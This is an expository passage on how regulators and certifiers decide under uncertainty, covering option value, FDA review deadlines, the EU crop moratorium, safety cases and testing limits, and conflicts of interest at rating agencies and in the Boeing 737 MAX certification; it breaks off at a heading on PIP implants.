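Stirling, who researches technology policy, defends precaution differently, arguing that it applies to every option, including doing nothing, and need not lead to a ban. A regulator can require monitoring, labelling, containment or insurance against damage. He also argues that restricting one technology helps its competitors, as restrictions on nuclear power help renewable energy, so precaution steers innovation instead of blocking it. That is true only where a competitor exists. Sunstein's objection also remains if the principle forbids whatever nobody has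 proved safe, because applying it to every option then rules them all out. Stirling avoids this by treating precaution as a way of investigating a technology rather than a rule for deciding, with more attention to what nobody knows and to the alternatives. This is reasonable, but it leaves the certifier without a standard when the investigation is over.

### When waiting pays

Stone was surprised that advocates of precaution so rarely mentioned option value, because it is one of their best arguments. Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to the development of natural areas. A developer can postpone flooding a valley but cannot reverse it. Arrow and Fisher showed that even someone with no particular dislike of risk should count the lost choice against going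 ahead.

Suppose that a new product has ten years of useful life and brings benefits of 10 a year if it is safe, or 100 in all. If it is unsafe, it causes a permanent loss of 300. A regulator thinks it 80% likely to be safe, which is above the decision threshold of 300/400, or 75%. The expected value of approving it now is

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

Now suppose that a one-year study would reveal for certain whether the product is safe. The regulator loses a year of benefits but never approves an unsafe product, so the expected value of waiting is

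0.8 × 90 = 72.

Waiting is much better, even though the product had already passed the threshold. But if nobody carries out a study, the regulator faces the same choice a year later with less to gain:

0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12.

| Situation | Approve now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is permanent, and a study settles the question | 20 | 72 |
| Harm is permanent, and nobody learns anything | 20 | 12 |
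| The regulator can halt the harm early, limiting the loss to 20, and a study settles the question | 76 | 72 |

The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If the regulator can withdraw the product before it does much damage, approving it and watching what happens is slightly better than waiting for even a perfect study.

An imperfect study can justify a delay. In the first case, waiting a year is worthwhile even if the study would expose only one in seven unsafe products, provided that it raised no false alarms. If the regulator learns nothing, each further year lowers the value of approval by another 8, to 4 after two years and −4 after three. The regulator would then be right to refuse a product that deserved approval at the start, on the same evidence, because the benefits left after the delay would no longer justify the risk.

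Delay without learning can do just as much damage when a regulator is putting off protection. British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. The government's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. According to the European Environment Agency, researchers did not begin to check this until 1989, and they eventually found that cows did. Experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease, then a favoured explanation for BSE, did not begin until 1996. Officials kept citing a lack of evidence when no one was doing the research that could provide it. The agency warns against "paralysis by analysis", meaning postponing protection to do more research.

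Some information is not available before release, however much anyone spends on testing. Stone observed that no experiment can show with confidence what would happen if greenhouse gases rose to two or four times their pre-industrial level. The OECD imagines a modern regulator who has to approve the first steam engine, and suggests small pilots and regular reviews instead of a single yes or no. A staged release gives the regulator some of the information that waiting cannot provide, but it is safe only if the first stage is too small to cause irreversible harm.

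### Drug lag

A drug application waiting unread in a queue is the clearest example of delay that produces no new knowledge. In 1962 Congress ended the rule that allowed a drug to be sold if the FDA did not object in time, so a slow review now kept a drug off the American market until it was finished. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained less that the FDA rejected drugs than that it took too long to approve them, a delay they called the drug lag.

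The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known early estimate of the cost in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). The number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. Peltzman used earlier data to predict how many would have appeared without the new law, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He concluded that patients had lost far more from missing or late drugs than they had saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on prescription drugs.

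Peltzman's prediction assumed that research would have stayed as productive as it was in the 1950s. Drug introductions also fell in Britain, which had not adopted the American law, so some of the decline would probably have happened without it. His total also combined drugs that arrived late with drugs that companies never developed because trials had become too expensive. A faster review would help only with the late drugs.

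One explanation for the delay is the regulator's incentives. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings, but if it delays a drug that would have saved lives, hardly anyone can tell which patients died as a result. *How Have User Fees Affected FDA* (Olson 2002) reports that scholars have therefore blamed the lag partly on excessive caution at the agency. A certifier with these incentives may set its standard well above the decision threshold without saying so, by asking for more time.

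### Deadlines

By 1992 the FDA had a large backlog of drug applications, and Congress was worried about patients who might benefit from the waiting drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. The Act let the agency charge drug companies fees to fund reviews. In exchange, the FDA agreed to deadlines: six months for priority drugs, those that promised a significant advance, and twelve months for most others. In 1997 it began shortening the twelve-month deadline to ten. It had to meet the deadline for nine applications in ten or risk losing the fees that paid for many of its reviewers.

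Unlike the 60-day rule of 1938, this deadline did not make approval automatic if the FDA failed to act. The FDA had to decide by the deadline, but it could refuse a drug or send the company a list of problems to fix. The company then had to apply again and wait through another cycle, so approval could still be slow even when the FDA decided on time.

Reviews did speed up. *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. The review staff grew from about 1,300 to 2,300 over roughly the same period. But for standard drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the median rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998.

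Some of the improvement would have come without the Act, since approval times were already falling. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, extended the earlier trend and estimated that approval times would have dropped from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. Approval times actually dropped to 14.2 months, which leaves 6.2 months of the 10-month drop attributable to the Act. But researchers at Michigan and Harvard found that the programme had no effect on approval times, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003). Both findings could be partly right if approvals sped up because there were more reviewers, regardless of who paid them.

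The deadlines also affected the timing of FDA approvals. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) calculated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in a given month. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth it had dropped by a factor of nearly twelve. Before 1992 there was no peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when the deadline did. This is strong evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching. Once a drug had missed its deadline, it no longer counted towards the target, and reviewers had less reason to hurry.

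It is harder to establish whether haste made the decisions worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of those approved shortly before a deadline, they reported, 14% were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious the FDA puts on a label, compared with 3% of the others. The agency said that it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline anyway.

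Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

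The 2012 study extended the period to 2007 and controlled for the disease each drug treated. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had odds of a new black box warning about 3.3 times as high, and odds of a safety withdrawal about 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that rushing did the harm at the end of the review, when the FDA settles label wording and risk management plans. Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli later reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they had corrected errors in the data and controlled for other differences between the drugs.

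A plausible rival explanation is that easy cases may win approval early, so the drugs that take the full time could be riskier for reasons unrelated to haste. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of them presumably difficult cases too. Harm to safety remains possible but unproven, although the bunching is well established. GAO's figures on withdrawals are also inconclusive. The share of newly approved drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56% for 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% for 1997 to 2000, but it rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the Act to 3.47% in the eight years after. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support a trend.

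Even if deadlines cause some bad approvals, they may still save more lives than those approvals take. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that faster access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken at most about 56,000. But they relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases, and the painkiller Vioxx alone may have done far more damage. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these were fatal and each death took 16 years of life, the lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths and over 600,000 lost years,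 about twice the highest estimate of the benefit.

Another FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a model, and nobody has shown that the agency would have refused Vioxx if it had taken longer. Still, the dispute shows how much one widely used product can change the assessment of a whole programme. It is also relevant to the deadlines that some people later proposed for AI reviews, because counting how many decisions were prompt would not reveal such an error.

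### Modified crops

European governments stopped approving genetically modified crops for several years, without rejecting the pending applications or changing the law to forbid the crops. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe the halt as a political decision by member states to give no more approvals until they had agreed on a stricter system. The halt in effect deferred applications indefinitely, leaving companies with no refusal to challenge and no date by which to expect an answer.

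The United States, Canada and Argentina, which exported genetically modified crops, took their dispute with the EU over approvals to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health requires members to complete their approval procedures without "undue delay". In September 2006, a WTO panel found that the EU had generally halted approvals and that this had caused undue delay, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The complainants had dated the start of the halt to October 1998, but the panel found that it lasted from June 1999 to August 2003, according to a trade-press article republished by the campaign network Our World Is Not for Sale. The panel also found undue delay for 24 of 27 individual products, according to the Global Farmer Network's *Decision on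 EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System*, written by supporters of the ruling.

The panel did not have to decide whether the crops were safe, and it declined to settle whether the precautionary principle was part of international law. Opponents of modified crops pointed out that other moratoriums might still be lawful, as the Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* explains. The panel separately ruled against nine national bans because the countries had not based them on risk assessments. The EU's approval process had already found the risks of those products acceptable.

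Option value is a partial defence of the halt. European governments were waiting more for new rules than for new facts about the crops, and in 2001 and 2003 they adopted stricter rules on monitoring, labelling and tracing. Such rules make mistakes easier to find and correct, which can justify some delay, but not obviously four years for crops that the EU's scientific committees had already cleared.

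The legal remedy was also slow. The panel took three years to report. Approvals had resumed by then, so it recommended no action on the general halt. According to a WTO news item (2010), the EU had authorised 34 modified products between the panel's creation and December 2010. At the meeting covered in that item, the United States complained that there had been no new approvals since August.

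## 1988 to 2009: the safety case and the limits of testing

A certifier has to decide what evidence would be enough to approve a system without relying on trust or waiting forever. British regulators of hazardous industries leave much of this work to the company that creates the danger. The company must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The method began with nuclear reactors in 1965 and spread after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. AI developers have since adopted it too, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses.

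### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as that an aircraft is safe to fly on maritime patrols. Its writers divide this into smaller and smaller sub-claims until each is narrow enough to check against test results, design calculations or maintenance records. They also write an argument for why the evidence supports each sub-claim and why the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, observed that writers often collect evidence and neglect the argument. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a British guide for military aircraft, repeats his warning that an argument is unfounded without evidence, which in turn needs an argument to explain it.

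Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any of these steps a "defeater". The table lists possible defeaters for a safety case about software that must shut down a reactor in an emergency.

| Part of the case | Example | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The shutdown system is safe enough for this reactor, run within stated limits | The operator later runs the reactor outside those limits |
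| Sub-claim | The software fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies | A broken sensor could prevent a shutdown even if the software works |
| Argument | The software handled 30,000 simulated emergencies, chosen to match real ones, without failing | The simulations leave out a kind of emergency that really happens |
| Evidence | Records of the 30,000 tests | The program that checked the results recorded some failures as passes |

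A long safety case can be weaker than it looks. If its top claim depends on ten sub-claims, each independently 99% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%.

Kelly argued that nobody can show a system to be safe without saying how people will use it. If the operator puts it to a new use, engineers have to check the safety argument again. He also wanted them to start writing the safety case early, while they could still change the design. Otherwise they may discover a problem that is too expensive to fix and produce what he called an apologetic safety case: "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

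### From reactors to oil platforms

The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 introduced a licensing system that required safety cases for British reactors. Most other industries followed detailed rules, which the government added piecemeal after accidents and could not keep up to date. A committee under Lord Robens, appointed in 1970, led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set general goals and left employers to work out how to meet them.

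On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety. He described a safety case as how an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator. In 1992, regulations based on his recommendations extended safety cases, which place the burden of proof on the operator, to offshore installations.

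The standard comes from the 1974 Act, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making a risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (2022), in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, tells its inspectors to expect an explicit argument that risks are ALARP. An operator that departs from good practice must show that following it would be grossly disproportionate.

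Suppose a safeguard would cost £3 million and prevent £2 million of expected harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the ALARP rule would probably require it, because the cost is not grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the safeguard cost £200 million, the operator could decline to install it. The rule therefore gives a certifier a reason to stop asking for more safeguards. But a plant may still be dangerous after its operator has taken every reasonable precaution. The Ministry of Defence requires a risk to be tolerable as well as ALARP.

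### What clean tests prove

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets. The chance that it passes n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regulator who wants 95% confidence can rule out any value of p that would give such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left-hand side is very close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 3, and

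p ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

As with drug trials, passing does not make the system 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what the regulator had reason to believe beforehand.

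A system that meets the regulator's requirement can still fail this examination. One that fails on average once in 30,000 uses is three times as reliable as required, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would then need about 47,000 tests in total, with no second failure, to meet the requirement.

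### Software and the billion-hour problem

Two papers from 1993 showed how far testing falls short of demonstrating the reliability people require of critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

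Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should conclude from a period without failures. After T clean hours, the chance that the program runs for at least another t hours is

T / (T + t).

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will run without failure for as long again as it already has. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would need to see a billion hours of testing without one. Someone who already had good reason to trust the program would need less testing, but a thousand hours would make them only slightly more confident that it could run for a million.

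Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because testers find the common faults first and the rare ones remain. In data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend from another experiment and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

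Engineers had hoped to do better by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing could easily miss a rare tendency to fail together. In one of their examples, a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, yet assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

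A developer's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a method of writing software has produced n successes and no failures, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next attempt still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may not match the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining several kinds of evidence would help, though by much less than critical systems needed.

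Aviation regulators left software faults out of the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft systems and asked developers to follow good practice. In *Design for validation*, an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority admits that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an airliner it had certified. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demanded a very low failure rate but accepted a method that could not establish it. Guidance for the British nuclear industry was more candid about the problem. Under it, assessors were never to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

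By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that this moved some of the doubt to the simulator and to the program that judges whether each result is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove. The limit depends on the system. Software that acts only in rare emergencies is much easier to test thoroughly than software that controls an aircraft several times a second.

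### Two conditions

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. If testers overlook a situation that makes up 2% of real use and in which the system fails one time in a hundred, the system could pass any number of their tests and still fail in 2 of every 10,000 real uses. A reliability figure from one setting does not carry over to another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert it. Tests must also be independent. A thousand copies of a system tested in the same storm provide less information than a thousand tested in different weather.

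The system must also stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, since it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. Strictly, engineers must restart the count of clean tests after every change, unless they have other grounds for thinking it harmless. Both conditions also matter when people treat years of trouble-free service as proof of safety.

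### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot air duct, probably after overflowing during the refuelling. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss, and his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books).

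The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several errors that a visit to the aircraft or a talk with its crews could have exposed.

| In the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|
| A detection and suppression system protects the area from fire | There was no such system in that area |
| The hot air duct is in use only when the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flights |
| Insulation reduces the temperature of the duct's surface | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
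| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings were leaking 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. BAE Systems had not properly dealt with 40% of the hazards, including the one that destroyed Nimrod XV230, and independent reviewers had failed to catch the problems.

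Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This was an informal version of the argument from clean tests, and it met neither condition. The aircraft had aged and been modified, and its use had changed to include heavy flying over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The record was not clean either, since crews had already seen fuel escape during air-to-air refuelling and re-enter the fuselage. Even a clean record would have proved less than people assumed, because a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without a particular kind of accident supports only the claim that such accidents happen less than about once in 100,000 hours.

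BAE Systems (2009) said it had learnt from its mistakes and made improvements. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, Haddon-Cave noted in a statement that December. The ministry also created the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable, but wanted them to be shorter and written in-house with the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would focus on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. The ministry rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

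### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who had helped run the experiment with 27 programs, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that the method itself encourages such failures. Her main concern was confirmation bias, because a team whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's findings. Leveson has also suggested that regulators come to share the point of view of the people who write the safety case, when they should be acting as adversaries.

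She added that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, called this a bold statement. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil at sea would be dangerous under any system of regulation. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without safety cases.

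The charge of confirmation bias is harder to dismiss. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias. Peter Ladkin (2014), in an email discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation did not suffer from it just as badly. His question is a fair objection to blaming safety cases in particular, but it gives no reason to think their writers are immune. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accepted that confirmation bias was a credible concern.

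The usual remedy is to make people look for reasons why the system might be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search vigorously for these reasons, called defeaters, and to record each one and how they resolved it. Reviewers can then see which objections the developers considered, and look for others. Developers also have to assess the doubts that remain.

A serious search for flaws could make a favourable safety case stronger evidence that a system is safe. Suppose that 90% of the systems that reach a regulator are safe, and that every safe system gets a favourable safety case. If 80% of unsafe systems get one too, a favourable case raises the probability that a system is safe only from 90% to about 92%. If critical reviewers cut that 80% to 10%, the probability rises to about 99%.

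The improvement depends on reviewers who can find real faults. Kelly warned in 2008 that organisations often recognised the skill of writing a safety case but overlooked the skill of challenging one. A former railway inspector had similarly told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

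## 2001 to 2019: certifiers paid or employed by those they certify

A reviewer whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to keep quiet about faults. Between 2001 and 2019, certifiers paid or employed by the companies they judged approved three products that did great harm: American mortgage securities, a French breast implant and the Boeing 737 MAX. In the same period, an experiment in India tested whether pollution auditors would be more honest if the companies they audited no longer chose or paid them.

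### What counts as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or certifier comes to favor the interests of those it oversees over the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. In his account, companies value the state's power to coerce, such as licensing rules that keep newcomers out, more than subsidies, which newcomers would share. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline industry and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

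A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article. The 1938 drug law, for example, did little to benefit drug makers. The theory also leaves out the opposite danger, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls corrosive capture, where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. A captured certifier might set a standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet, or approve whatever those companies submit.

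Companies also influence regulators in ordinary and useful ways, such as by explaining how their products work. To distinguish capture from this kind of influence, Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute. The accuser must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this change and did enough to have plausibly caused part of it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way to settle what the public interest requires is to look at the laws Congress has passed.

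Much well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new federal railway commission, because he expected it to gradually adopt the railways' point of view. His letter shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none, while under strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced entirely. They accept that they will miss some cases by requiring proof of intent. This is a serious limitation when judging certifiers, since an auditor may shade a report to keep a client who never asked for the favor, and the report is just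 as misleading even though nobody intended to harm the public.

### Four channels

A company can influence its certifier through payment, the choice of certifier, control of information, and jobs.

Payment and choice usually go together, but they have different effects. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, yet none of them can take its application to a more lenient agency. A company that can choose its certifier makes the fee depend on the verdict. Suppose that an honest report would lose an auditor the client, whose future business is worth v in profit. A false report has a probability q of exposure, which would cost the auditor D. The false report pays if

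v > qD.

Suppose a client is worth 5 a year to an auditor for ten years, and exposure would cost the auditor a licence worth 1,000. The auditor then gains by lying unless the chance of exposure is at least 5%. If somebody else assigns the auditor, the auditor has almost nothing to gain by lying, unless the company offers a bribe. Checking the auditor's work raises the chance of exposure.

Even a certifier who has no wish to please the company may see only what the company shows. The hope of a later job at the company can also influence a certifier's staff. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but not those of the other companies they rated. This is much better evidence of bias than an official's later move into the industry.

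| Certifier | Who paid | Who chose | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agencies | Seller of the security | Seller of the security | Seller of the security |
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Certifier of the implant maker PIP | PIP | PIP | PIP's documents and announced visits |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat before the reform | Factory | Factory | The auditor's own measurements, if any |

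### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Banks, pension funds and their regulators relied on ratings to decide which securities were safe enough to hold, which made the rating agencies certifiers in practice. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) once charged investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the issuers, who sell the securities.

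Between 2000 and 2007 Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating in 2006, according to the commission that investigated the financial crisis for Congress. An issuer could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay up front, so that an agency earned something even if the issuer disliked its opinion.

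*Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Some people in the agency evidently had a better idea of the risks than its ratings reflected, so the ratings were probably not just the result of misjudging the housing market, as many others did.

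In 1974, S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Moody's already charged issuers and rated many of the same bonds, so comparing the two agencies' ratings provides a direct test of whether issuers' money raises ratings. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's when investors paid, and that S&P's ratings rose to match after the change. The ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring S&P larger fees or had lower credit quality. This pattern fits a conflict of interest better than the possibility that issuers gave S&P more private information once they became its customers.

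Comparisons of agencies with different payment models are less consistent. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower than the subscriber-paid agency Rapid Ratings to identify default risk, and worse at ranking borrowers by risk. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid ones and found no general advantage for either model. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. These agencies differ in more than who pays them, so the change within S&P is better evidence of how payment affects ratings.

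Investors have conflicts of interest too, since one who already holds a bond would not welcome a downgrade. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants slanted their ratings to suit their clients' positions, though less so if the rated company had sophisticated investors. Competition may help more than changing who pays, because an outside opinion makes a generous rating easier to spot. The CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality…* (2014) reports that S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk after Egan-Jones began covering the same companies.

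### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but Boeing's own employees did much of the work. Since 2009 the agency had let Boeing run an internal unit whose members could make findings on the government's behalf. Boeing selected and paid them. The FAA at first kept control of most of the certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

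Delegation made the FAA more dependent on what Boeing disclosed. The original version of MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the software to low-speed flight. The inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing it to the agency. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposals for certifying it were adequate.

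Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, which let the software rely on one sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Investigators for the majority on the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this test. The investigators found no evidence that any of these employees had told the agency.

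The investigators also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing controlled their pay and careers, and it was racing to catch up with a rival aircraft from Airbus.

Concealment, rather than regulatory capture, explains much of the failure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided what training airlines had to provide, although a jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged. But the House investigators also described occasions closer to capture, when FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including over the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables.

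Ending delegation would not have been enough. In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own staff estimated that an uncorrected 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Delegation had existed for decades while flying became far safer, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do without it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required the agency to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them. The law also required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information.

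### The PIP implants

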